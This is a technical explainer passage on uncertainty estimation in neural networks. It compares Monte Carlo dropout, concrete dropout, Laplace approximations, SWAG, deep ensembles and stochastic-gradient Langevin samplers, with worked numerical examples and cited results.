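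1. The log-likelihood is a sum over training examples. Drawing one mask per example and computing the log-probability of its label gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over q. Dropout training already does this.
2. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, the negative log-probability is τ times half the squared error, plus a constant. For classification it is the usual cross-entropy, with τ = 1.
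3. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance 1/l², the divergence from the prior is approximately ((1 − r)l²/2)·‖M‖² plus a constant, which is a penalty on large weights.
4. Dividing everything by Nτ gives the dropout loss, with λ = (1 − r)l²/(2Nτ).

Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is therefore minimising the variational objective for some prior, even if they never chose one. For a classifier trained on 50,000 images with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, the formula gives l² = 20, a prior variance of 0.05 for each weight.

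The original derivation starts from a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each takes the previous one's output as input. Gal and Ghahramani approximate each kernel by an average over randomly drawn functions, which become the network's hidden units.

### Predicting with T passes

The procedure is short:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. Run the new input through the network T times with dropout on, drawing a new mask each time.
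3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Measure how far the T outputs differ.

For regression, if ŷₜ is the output of pass t and ȳ is their average, the predictive variance is

1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

Suppose that four passes give 1.6, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4, and that τ is 4. The prediction is their mean, 2.0. The total variance is 0.335, of which 0.25 comes from the noise and 0.085 is model uncertainty, measured by the differences between the passes.

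For classification, the T probability lists give a mutual information, as the three weight settings in the earlier table did. This number doesn't show which classes the passes disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it among the classes. Each class's share is approximately the variance of its probability across the passes, divided by twice its average probability. In a screening test, a doctor could then tell whether the passes disagree between two harmless grades of a disease or between a harmless grade and a dangerous one.

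Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average prediction. The passes don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

### Why the method spread

Monte Carlo dropout works on existing networks and adds no parameters, whereas Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters. By 2021 it was a mainstream method in medical imaging, where, according to Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), it had a reputation as a "free lunch".

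In an early demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and tested them far beyond the end of the training data. The standard dropout network confidently predicted a senseless value. Leaving dropout on during prediction did not improve the average prediction, but the spread of a ReLU network's predictions grew with distance from the data. The spread of a tanh network's predictions stayed bounded, so how well the spread signaled unfamiliar inputs depended on the activation function. Another network, trained on handwritten digits, classified a rotated 1 as a 5 at some angles, but its outputs over 100 passes varied widely at those angles.

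They also tested small networks on ten regression datasets, where dropout gave a better average log-likelihood than an older variational method and a competing method called probabilistic backpropagation. On a dataset of Boston house prices, dropout scored −2.46, probabilistic backpropagation −2.57 and the variational method −2.90. But the same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59, so about 70% of dropout's lead over the variational method on this dataset did not come from the masks.

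### A spread that more data does not reduce

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that its variance may not shrink as the training set grows. For example, a network with one weight, w = 2, and a dropout rate of 0.1 has an output at x = 1 of 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The mean is 1.8 and the variance is 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so if the rate is fixed and the weight settles to a constant, the variance stays at 0.36 however much data arrives, whereas the variance of an exact posterior would shrink towards zero.

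The one-weight model from earlier shows the contrast, with its N(0, 1) prior, noise variance of 1 and labels that average 2. For n observations, the dropout objective, averaged over the masks, is

(n/2)·0.9·(2 − w)² + (0.9/2)·w² + constant

This is smallest at w = 2n/(n + 1).

| Observations | Trained w | Dropout mean | Dropout variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.292 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
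| 99 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 0.353 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 1.998 | 1.80 | 0.359 | 1.998 | 0.001 |

The dropout variance actually rises slightly, because the influence of the prior fades and the trained weight grows.

Ian Osband made this objection in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer generalized it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They proved that copying every example in the training set doesn't change the distribution a network ends up with if the dropout rate and weight penalty are fixed, because the training loss is an average over examples and stays the same. A Bayesian would treat the copies as new observations, and in the one-weight model doubling nine observations to 18 would cut the posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.053. Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived, but the point about the fixed rate doesn't depend on copying.

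One weight is an extreme case. Osband and colleagues also worked out the spread for a linear network whose output is the sum of d units that dropout can switch off:

standard deviation = mean × √( r / (d(1 − r)) )

For one unit and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is a third of the mean, and for 100 units it is a thirtieth. A wide network can therefore have a small spread, but the spread depends on the width and dropout rate, which the designer chooses, and on the data only through their average. Osband and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, whose spread did not converge as they added training data. An ensemble trained on resampled data gave a much more sensible spread.

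This matters most when an agent uses the spread to decide how much to explore. Suppose an agent is choosing between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. It estimates each machine's payout with 10 units, drops each unit with probability one half, and picks the machine with the higher estimate. On about one choice in 1,000, dropout removes every unit that supports the better machine, and the agent then picks the worse machine at least half the time. These mistakes never stop, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of plays. With better approximations to the posterior, the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

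Gal and Ghahramani's experiment with an agent fits this argument. Their agent moved around a simulated room collecting rewards, and it chose each action with a new dropout mask. It reached a reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. They said this was because it was still sampling random moves.

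### An objective that is not well defined

Other critics object to the derivation. The divergence of q from the posterior is defined only if q gives no probability to any region that has zero posterior probability. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and under a Gaussian prior any such set has zero posterior probability. The divergence that dropout supposedly minimises is therefore undefined.

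Gal and Ghahramani treat each point in their derivation as a very narrow Gaussian of width σ. They note that the divergence goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, so they fix σ at the relative rounding precision of computer arithmetic (about 10⁻³³ in one high-precision format). This makes the term that would otherwise go to infinity a large constant.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, put this repair on a firmer footing (Ghahramani is an author of both papers). They proved that if one subtracts a suitable constant while the Gaussians narrow, the divergence approaches a finite limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence:

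E_q( log q(θ) − log p(θ) )

Here q(θ) is the probability of a point, while p(θ) is a density. Another repair, replacing the continuous weights with a fine grid, leads to the same limit. That limit has the same gradients as Gal and Ghahramani's objective, so dropout training itself doesn't change.

The ordinary evidence lower bound, however, can't exceed the log evidence, so people can also use it to compare priors. The quasi-KL version loses some of this interpretation because it has a different upper limit, which depends on the set of points that dropout uses. Choosing the prior by maximising the quasi-KL version could therefore favour priors that suit dropout. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why practitioners usually have to search for the prior's settings using validation data.

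An approximation with this defect can still be useful. Suppose we approximate the posterior of the two weights from the previous section, which have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, by a Gaussian confined to a line. Hron and colleagues show that the best line under the quasi-KL divergence follows the direction of greatest variance. This approximation gives the sum of the weights the correct variance of 3.8, but gives their difference a variance of 0 instead of 0.2. The mean-field Gaussian, whose divergence is well defined, gave a variance of 0.38 for both the sum and the difference.

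Hron and colleagues found a more serious fault in Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies each unit's output by a random number drawn from around 1. Its Bayesian derivation uses a prior density proportional to 1/|w|, which can't be normalised because its integral is infinite. They proved that in ordinary networks the posterior can't be normalised either. Their earlier paper, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), calls the Bayesian interpretation "technically flawed". The training objective still behaves reasonably, and they recommend viewing it as a form of penalised maximum likelihood.

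### Where the points lie

Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with 10 weights, whose exact posterior has a formula, and listed all 1,024 weight settings that dropout produced. None matched the true model, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero, and its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.8 for a Gaussian that included all the correlations between weights.

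This test is too strict on its own, because deep ensembles also fail it. They put all their probability on a handful of separately trained networks, yet Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard.

Their more damaging observation is that the points' locations are not evidence of what else the data would allow, because every point comes from one trained setting with some of its weights replaced by zeros. Dropout always produces many separate points, even if the true posterior has a single peak. For example, if training the two-weight network y = vwx + noise ends at the peak v = w = 1.37, and dropout removes each weight with probability 0.1, the four possible settings are (1.37, 1.37), (1.37, 0), (0, 1.37) and (0, 0). The last three all predict zero and have a combined probability of 0.19, although labels that average 2 make a prediction of zero extremely implausible. The other true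 peak, at v = w = −1.37, is not among the four.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another description of the method, in which each weight has an on/off variable that is part of the prior. Dropout then keeps a point estimate of the weights and samples the on/off variables from the prior, without updating them on the data. This also explains why the spread doesn't shrink. A proper approximation would fit the probabilities of the on/off variables to the data, as methods that learn the dropout rate do.

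### Choosing or learning the dropout rate

The simplest reply to these objections is to tune the dropout rate. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) searches over both the rate and the precision τ. It also notes that some later papers trained their own methods to convergence but compared them with dropout results from a time-limited experiment. Gal and Ghahramani reported that their results improved considerably when they trained for ten times longer.

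Tuning the dropout rate can bring the average spread of the predictions close to their average error on validation data. But the best rate changes as the dataset grows, so the search would have to be repeated whenever data are added. Each search trains the network many times, which takes a lot of compute for large networks, and an agent that learns as it acts has no fixed dataset on which to search.

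Concrete dropout learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. Ordinary backpropagation can't do this, because a mask made of zeros and ones doesn't change smoothly with the rate. Concrete dropout replaces each z with

z = sigmoid( ( log((1 − r)/r) + log(u/(1 − u)) ) / t )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For r = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 1, and u = 0.05 gives 0.0006. The values are nearly always close to 0 or 1, but a small change in r now changes z slightly, so r has a gradient.

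Learning the dropout rate requires a term in the objective that ordinary dropout can ignore. The divergence from the prior includes a reward for the entropy of the masks, which is constant when the rate is fixed. When the rate can change, this reward pushes it towards one half, while the data push it down wherever dropping units harms the fit. The fit is summed over all the training examples and the reward is not, so the data have more influence as the dataset grows, and the rate can fall.

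In the one-weight model, the best rate under the quasi-KL objective has a formula:

r = 1 / (1 + exp( 2n²/(n + 1) ))

After one observation with a label of 2, r is 0.27 and the variance of the output at x = 1 is 0.20, against 0.5 for the exact posterior. After three observations that average 2, the variance is 0.024 against 0.25. After nine, r is about one in eleven million, and the variance is 0.0000003 against 0.1. Learning the rate therefore makes the spread shrink with more data, but here much too fast. Dropout can only replace w with 0, and nine observations are enough to rule that out. A large network loses much less when one of its many units is dropped, so its rate needn't fall this sharply. Osband and colleagues accept that concrete dropout improves the variational approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it gets to exact Bayesian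 inference.

### Use and reputation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often choose the dropout rate by hand. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) adds a dropout layer after each batch normalisation in an existing image-style network and searches over the rate and the weight decay. Accuracy peaked clearly for rates between 8% and 18%, and the study used the most accurate rate, 12.5%. Choosing the rate by accuracy only loosely constrains the size of the spread. In the one-weight example with w = 2, raising the rate from 8% to 18% increases the variance from 0.29 to 0.59.

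*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) offers a different defense of the method, by analogy with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by training a model on many random resamples of the data and comparing the results. On this view, each mask removes part of what the network has learned, so comparing masks is like comparing resamples, and a higher dropout rate gives a larger spread. The paper describes dropout's uncertainty estimates as often well calibrated, but acknowledges that applying masks at prediction time is not exactly equivalent to training on different data. The analogy is weakest on dataset size, because the spread of a real bootstrap shrinks as the dataset grows, while dropout's spread need not.

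Other recent papers are less favourable to Monte Carlo dropout, including *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025). Toure and Stephens cite earlier work in which ensembles gave better calibrated uncertainty. In their own experiments, the quality of the posterior approximation affected the uncertainty at least as much as the choice of score. Gillis and Trappenberg still count Monte Carlo dropout among the five main families of methods, but they report that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that reach several separate peaks of the posterior. One of the methods they list, Masksembles (2021), is a compromise between dropout and an ensemble that replaces dropout's random masks with a fixed set.

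## Laplace approximations, deep ensembles and sampling

Monte Carlo dropout gets a distribution from an ordinary trained network, but the distribution's width depends mostly on the dropout rate the user chooses. The Laplace approximation also starts from an ordinary trained network, but it estimates the width from the data, treating a weight as well determined if a small change to it raises the loss a lot.

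### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

As before, J(θ) = −log p(θ) − log p(D | θ) is the ordinary training loss. Training ends near a minimum θ̂, where the gradient is zero, so close to θ̂ the loss is approximately quadratic:

J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−J(θ)), and the exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian:

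p(θ | D) ≈ N( θ̂, H⁻¹ )

In the one-weight model, the second derivative after n observations is 1 + n everywhere, so the variance of the Laplace approximation is 1/(1 + n), which falls as data arrive. With nine observations, the approximation is N(1.8, 0.1), which is the exact posterior.

The two-weight network y = vwx + noise is a harder test because its posterior isn't Gaussian. At the peak v = w = 1.37, the Hessian has 18 on its diagonal and 16 off it. Its inverse gives each weight a variance of 0.26 and the pair a correlation of −0.89. The correlation is negative because raising v while lowering w leaves the product vw nearly unchanged.

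We can predict with this Gaussian either by drawing weight settings from it and running the network with each, or by linearising, which replaces the network with its tangent at θ̂. Linearising gives a Gaussian output with variance gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, without any sampling. In this example it is far more accurate. The output at x = 1 has an exact posterior mean of 1.86 and a variance of 0.113. Linearising gives 1.89 and 0.111, while sampling gives 1.65 and 0.237. Sampling does worse because the settings of v and w that fit the data lie along a curve, while the Gaussian extends in a straight line, so many of its samples fall off the curve and fit badly.

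The approximation leaves out the other peak, which does no harm here because the weights at both peaks compute the same function. But it would also leave out a peak whose weights compute a different function, and improving the Hessian cannot fix that.

### Kronecker-factored and last-layer versions

For a network with 11.2 million weights, H has about 125 trillion entries. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two modern ways to shrink it, both of which work on a trained network.

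The Kronecker-factored version handles each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. For a single training example, the entry that links the weight from input i to output j with the weight from input k to output l is aᵢaₖ times the second derivative of the loss with respect to outputs j and l, where a is the list of inputs to the layer. The approximation replaces the average of this product over the training set with the product of the two averages. That leaves two matrices of a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the approximated block.

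Treating layers separately discards the correlations between them. In the two-weight network, v and w belong to different layers, so their correlation of −0.89 is lost and the linearised variance at x = 1 rises from 0.111 to 0.210.

The last-layer version treats every weight before the final layer as known. This leaves a linear model on fixed features, whose posterior is exactly Gaussian for numerical labels with Gaussian noise. Class labels still require the Laplace approximation, but the Hessian is small. A final layer with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,120 weights and a Hessian of 26 million entries. In the two-weight network, fixing w at 1.37 gives a variance of 0.105, close to the exact 0.113, because v can produce any change in the product that w can. The variance may not be as close in a large network, since the last-layer version leaves out all uncertainty about the features.

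Even this limited distribution corrects the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data, where the gap between two logits grows in proportion to distance. Uncertainty in the last-layer weights makes the standard deviation of the gap grow in proportion to distance too. If the standard deviation is always half the gap, the gap has a 97.7% probability of being positive at every distance, and the averaged confidence levels off near that figure. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues with this remedy.

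### SWAG

SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging Gaussian, avoids the Hessian by recording where the optimiser goes.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the low-loss region and do not settle.
3. After each pass through the data, save the weights and update running averages of each weight and its square.
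4. Fit a Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the weights. Its covariance combines the individual variances with correlations estimated from the last 20 or so saved settings.
5. Draw weight settings from the Gaussian and average their predictions.

This takes about 22 numbers per weight, or roughly 250 million for the 11.2-million-weight network. The learning rate can distort the estimated posterior because it affects how far the weights move. In the one-weight model, doubling a small learning rate nearly doubles the variance of the weights visited, though the data and the true posterior stay the same. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) therefore describes the Bayesian interpretation of ordinary gradient descent as only approximate.

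Like the Laplace approximation, SWAG fits a Gaussian over the weights around one trained network. Its extension, MultiSWAG, fits one around each of several independently trained networks.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. The recipe is to train M copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights, and then average their predictions:

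p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

Mutual information measures how much the M predictions disagree, as it did for the three weight settings in the first table. Training and prediction each take M times the computation of a single network.

The usual losses are convex, so the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of its members. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average to 0.399. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, calls this perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. The guarantee is relative to the average member and does not depend on Bayes' rule.

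### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Some papers argue that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. With common priors, most of the posterior probability should lie near the weight settings that fit the data best, and separate training runs find several of these. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* therefore treats the ensemble members as approximate samples from the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and states the assumptions it requires.

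Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove that deep ensembles do not sample from the posterior. Each member ends at the minimum whose basin contains its starting point, so the probability of reaching a given minimum is the probability that the random start falls in its basin. Suppose 70% of starts lead to minimum A, while the posterior puts 90% of its probability around minimum B. About 70% of the ensemble's members will still end at A, and adding members only brings the share closer to 70%. Wild and colleagues conclude that the method is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

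They also derived two corrected versions. Adding the right amount of random noise to each training step makes the members converge to the posterior, and a further term can push the members apart. On eight small regression datasets, however, the plain ensemble scored best on three, the noisy one on three and the repulsive one on two. To explain this, they built a loss with 2,000 minima and trained 20 members on it with each method. With each method, 16 of the 20 ended alone in a minimum. When there are far more minima than members, noise moves each member around in the basin of its minimum without carrying it to a better one, so the theoretical advantage hardly affects the results.

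Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue for the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior, a practice known as empirical Bayes. The evidence p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. These weights all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all maximise the likelihood is such a posterior, so averaging its members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging under that prior.

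The proof is correct, but a prior with all its probability on one maximiser is just as good by this criterion, so a single network also performs exact Bayesian averaging, with no model uncertainty. In the one-weight model, the likelihood has a single maximum, at θ = 2, so the learned prior would put all its probability there after only nine noisy observations. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal, that their result does not determine which gives the best uncertainty, and that such priors arguably trivialise Bayesian inference. They also point out that their result does not contradict that of Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance.

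An ensemble measures the disagreement between separate solutions but misses the uncertainty around each one. In the same model, if every member trains with the usual penalty on large weights, they all end at θ = 1.8 and make identical predictions at every input, while the exact posterior has a variance of 0.1. In the two-weight network, the members split between the two peaks but still all make the same prediction. In a network with many different solutions, the disagreement between them may be the larger part of the uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles do well in practice despite the theorem.

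*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a frequentist account that needs no prior over weights. It relates ensembles to the bootstrap, which estimates how much the fitted model would change if the data were different. In *Flowing with Confidence*, De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026) object that ensembles measure variation between models, while they want to know how reliable the one model that generated a given image or crystal structure is. Under the definition of model uncertainty used here, however, that variation is what should be measured.

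A more damaging objection is that the benefit of ensembles may have little to do with disagreement among their members. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, Abe and co-workers found in 2022 and 2024 that a single larger network that was as accurate as an ensemble also matched the quality of its uncertainty. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained in advance to predict the missing labels in new tables of data. With 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size did roughly as well as a single network of the next size up. Both comparisons concern the quality of the predicted probabilities, so they leave open whether disagreement is useful for choosing what to learn next.

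### Langevin dynamics, step by step

Sampling can supply the local spread that ensembles lack. The simplest sampler for a neural network is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise added to every step:

θ ← θ − ε J′(θ) + √(2ε) · z

The step size is ε, and z is a fresh random number from N(0, 1) for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards a minimum and the noise pushes them away. With small steps, the two effects balance when the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

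In the one-weight model J′(θ) = 10θ − 18. With ε = 0.01 the update becomes

θ ← 0.9θ + 0.18 + 0.141z

Starting from θ = 1 with a draw of z = 0.5, the next value is 1.15. Without noise, the sequence would settle at 1.8. With noise, it keeps moving, and its long-run mean is 1.8 and its variance is 0.105, compared with 0.1 for the exact posterior. The excess variance comes from the finite step size. The variance is 0.133 at ε = 0.05 and 0.1005 at ε = 0.001.

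With small steps, successive values are nearly the same. At ε = 0.01, it takes about 19 steps to get the equivalent of one independent sample, and at ε = 0.001 it takes about 199. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each move to cancel the step-size error exactly, allows larger steps in principle. But the standard test needs the loss on the whole training set, and in networks with millions of weights it rejects nearly every move unless the steps are tiny. Sommer and Rügamer recommend leaving the test out, arguing that a poor starting point or too few samples usually causes more error than the step size.

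### Stochastic-gradient samplers

The exact gradient also needs the whole training set. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, estimates it from a small batch:

1. Start from a set of weights, usually those of a trained network.
2. Draw B of the N training examples at random and compute the gradient of their log-probability.
3. Multiply it by N/B, so that the batch stands in for the full dataset, and add the gradient of the log-prior.
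4. Take a step of size ε in that direction and add noise with variance 2ε.
5. Discard the early steps, then save the weights at intervals.
6. Run each new input through all the saved networks and average the predictions.

The batch adds its own noise, which makes the samples too spread out. Suppose each batch in the one-weight model is one of the nine labels, and the labels have a variance of 1. At ε = 0.01, the batch noise raises the variance of the samples from 0.105 to 0.148. At ε = 0.001, the variance with the batch noise is only 0.105, because the variance of the batch noise is proportional to ε², while that of the added noise is proportional to ε.

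Later samplers reduce the bias or move through the space of weights faster. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a velocity, so they keep moving in a consistent direction for a while, and adds friction and noise to the velocity. Cyclical samplers repeatedly raise and lower the step size, using large steps to reach new regions and small ones to sample them.

In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024), Paulin, Whalley and colleagues shuffle the data into batches, go through them once, and then go through the same batches in reverse, which cancels much of the batch error. They prove that, for losses with a single minimum, halving the step size cuts the bias to a quarter, whereas with standard stochastic-gradient methods it only halves the bias.

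They also keep the sampler near its starting point, which is the average of the weights over the last few passes of training. A penalty discourages any weight from moving much more than 0.14 from that average, so the samples come from a deliberately narrowed posterior. In the one-weight model, this penalty would cut the variance from 0.1 to 0.017. The narrowed version did better in their experiments than samplers aimed at the full posterior. This is a practical argument for narrowing, but the need for it weakens the claim that sampling avoids the restrictive assumptions of other methods.

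Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, start from a sampler that moves at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change direction. They add no noise because the mini-batches already provide some. They prove that if the batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the samples come from the wrong distribution, and they correct for this by rescaling each weight according to how noisy its gradient is. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, the correction cut their measure of bias from 0.502 to 0.055. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics scored 0.189, and sampling without batch noise scored 0.0001.

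Large networks also needed a safeguard. The sampler should conserve a quantity analogous to energy, so it undoes any step that changes this quantity unusually much. Without the safeguard, accuracy at sorting photographs into ten classes fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

### Sommer and Rügamer's case for sampling

The claim that sampling now takes about as long as training is recent. In February 2025, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues wrote in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that sampling still took considerably longer than non-Bayesian methods, even for small networks, and proposed a sampler to speed it up.

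Sommer and Rügamer first train several networks, as for a deep ensemble, and then start one sampling chain from each. Ordinary training is good at finding regions that fit the data, while a sampler that starts from random weights spends most of its time looking for one. The trained networks cover different peaks, and the chains explore the area around each one. The chains can run in parallel.

In their small example, a network of about 700 weights predicted measurements of aerofoils. A single chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, and the ensemble took longer even though its members trained in parallel. The test is fair to the ensemble because it had the larger computing budget.

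For larger networks, they cite three vision results from other papers. The measure is the log predictive density, the mean log-probability that the averaged prediction gives to the true label. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. Paulin and colleagues report the same quantity with the opposite sign.

| Network | Images | Comparison | Log predictive density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of 8 | −0.303 | 90.0% |
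| | | Sampling, 8 chains | −0.260 | 91.4% |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Imagenette | Ensemble of 4 | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| | | Sampling, 4 chains | −0.771 | 77.3% |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 | One network, averaged weights | −0.562 | 89.4% |
| | | Sampling, 1 chain | −0.309 | 89.8% |

The ResNet-18 and transformer results come from a paper by Sommer, Diao and colleagues, including Rügamer. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, the change from −0.303 to −0.260 means the typical probability given to the true label rose from about 74% to 77%. The older cyclical sampler did just as well, with −0.258 and 91.4%, so the gain comes from sampling in general rather than from the new method.

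The comparison also favours sampling more than it appears to, because sampling used about twice as much computation as the eight-network ensemble in the table. Each of the eight chains began from a trained network, and the sampling phase took about 10% longer than the training had, so together they took roughly as much computation as training 17 networks. A larger ensemble would probably have closed some of the gap, though the aerofoil example suggests it might not have closed all of it.

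On Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs, the improvement in log predictive density is large but depends on the step size. The table shows the best result from the four step sizes that Sommer, Diao and colleagues tried. With a step a third larger, the score was −1.059, worse than the ensemble's. The two older samplers scored −0.782 and −0.784 at their best settings, far closer to the new method than to the ensemble.

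The 73-million-weight figure comes from Paulin and colleagues, who ran one chain from one trained network in each of four runs. They did not test an ensemble of these large networks, so the result shows only that sampling around a network beats using that network alone. The evidence for this is strong, with a calibration error of 0.005 against 0.014. On smaller networks, they compared ensembles of equal size for classifying clothing, hair colour and chest X-rays. Sampling gave small gains in accuracy and clear gains in calibration.

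Sampling the 73-million-weight network took 60 passes through the data, after 30 passes of training. On a small language model, Sommer, Diao and colleagues report that sampling took 2.6 times as long as training. In these cases, the claim that sampling takes about as much computation as training is therefore right to within a factor of three, and sampling still takes far less computation than older methods.

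Sommer and Rügamer add that sampling beat both variational inference and the Laplace approximation on the ResNet-18 measures. The underlying results, for methods that start from a single network, are less clear-cut:

| One ResNet-18, no ensembling | Accuracy | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.4% | −0.439 |
| Laplace approximation | 89.2% | −0.453 |
| Variational inference (IVON) | 87.4% | −1.616 |
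| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 87.2% | −0.387 |
| Cyclical sampler | 88.4% | −0.365 |
| New microcanonical sampler | 88.6% | −0.355 |

The samplers have the best log predictive density, but the Laplace approximation has the highest accuracy. The network used for the Laplace approximation was trained with its own learning rate and weight penalty, so its accuracy may have little to do with the Gaussian. IVON's score is far worse than that of an ordinary network, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Shen and colleagues report. Sommer, Diao and colleagues ran IVON with default settings and a single sample, but searched step sizes over five or six orders of magnitude for the samplers. The table is therefore good evidence that samplers improve on an ordinary network, but it gives little indication of how they compare with well-tuned variational training.

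### Convergence and the price of prediction

Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic compute budget, so sampling is also approximate. They also consider the standard checks unreliable. Comparing weights across chains is uninformative because very different weights can produce the same function. Comparing predictions scores chains higher when they agree, although the reason for running several chains is to find different functions.

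Convergence checks within one region are more successful. Paulin and colleagues ran four chains around each of 16 trained networks and found that the chains around a given network reached the same average loss. This supports convergence to their narrowed distribution, though they acknowledge that this distribution can be far from the full posterior. It doesn't show how much probability each region should get. Giving every chain equal weight lets the random starting points determine those proportions, the same fault that Wild and colleagues found in ensembles.

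Prediction is the bigger practical obstacle. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. Ten chains of 1,000 samples, as in the aerofoil example, would give that figure, because each core would run 1,000 forward passes. The ResNet-18 experiment kept 100 samples from each of eight chains, so a prediction needs 800 passes, compared with eight for the ensemble. Storing those 800 samples at 32-bit precision would take about 36 gigabytes.

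They propose saving nearly all the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions, which they call distillation. They describe distillation as underexplored and expect practitioners not to adopt sampling without it. An evidential network needs only one pass to make a prediction, and a linearised Laplace approximation can also avoid repeated passes, so the objection to the computation sampling requires now mostly concerns prediction rather than training.

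## Does evidential uncertainty fall as data grows?

An evidential network's single forward pass is an advantage only if the network's scores behave like uncertainty. In particular, its epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate. The exact posterior of the one-weight model meets this requirement, with variance 1/(1 + n) after n observations. Counting balls drawn from the urn, starting from Dir(1,1,1), also meets it, with vacuity 3/(3 + n) after n draws. The epistemic uncertainty from dropout with a fixed rate does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

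Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman applied this test to evidential networks in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They required expected uncertainty to fall as the sample grows, and the second-order distribution to narrow to a single point with unlimited data. The losses they studied did not meet both requirements.

### The output that the losses aim for

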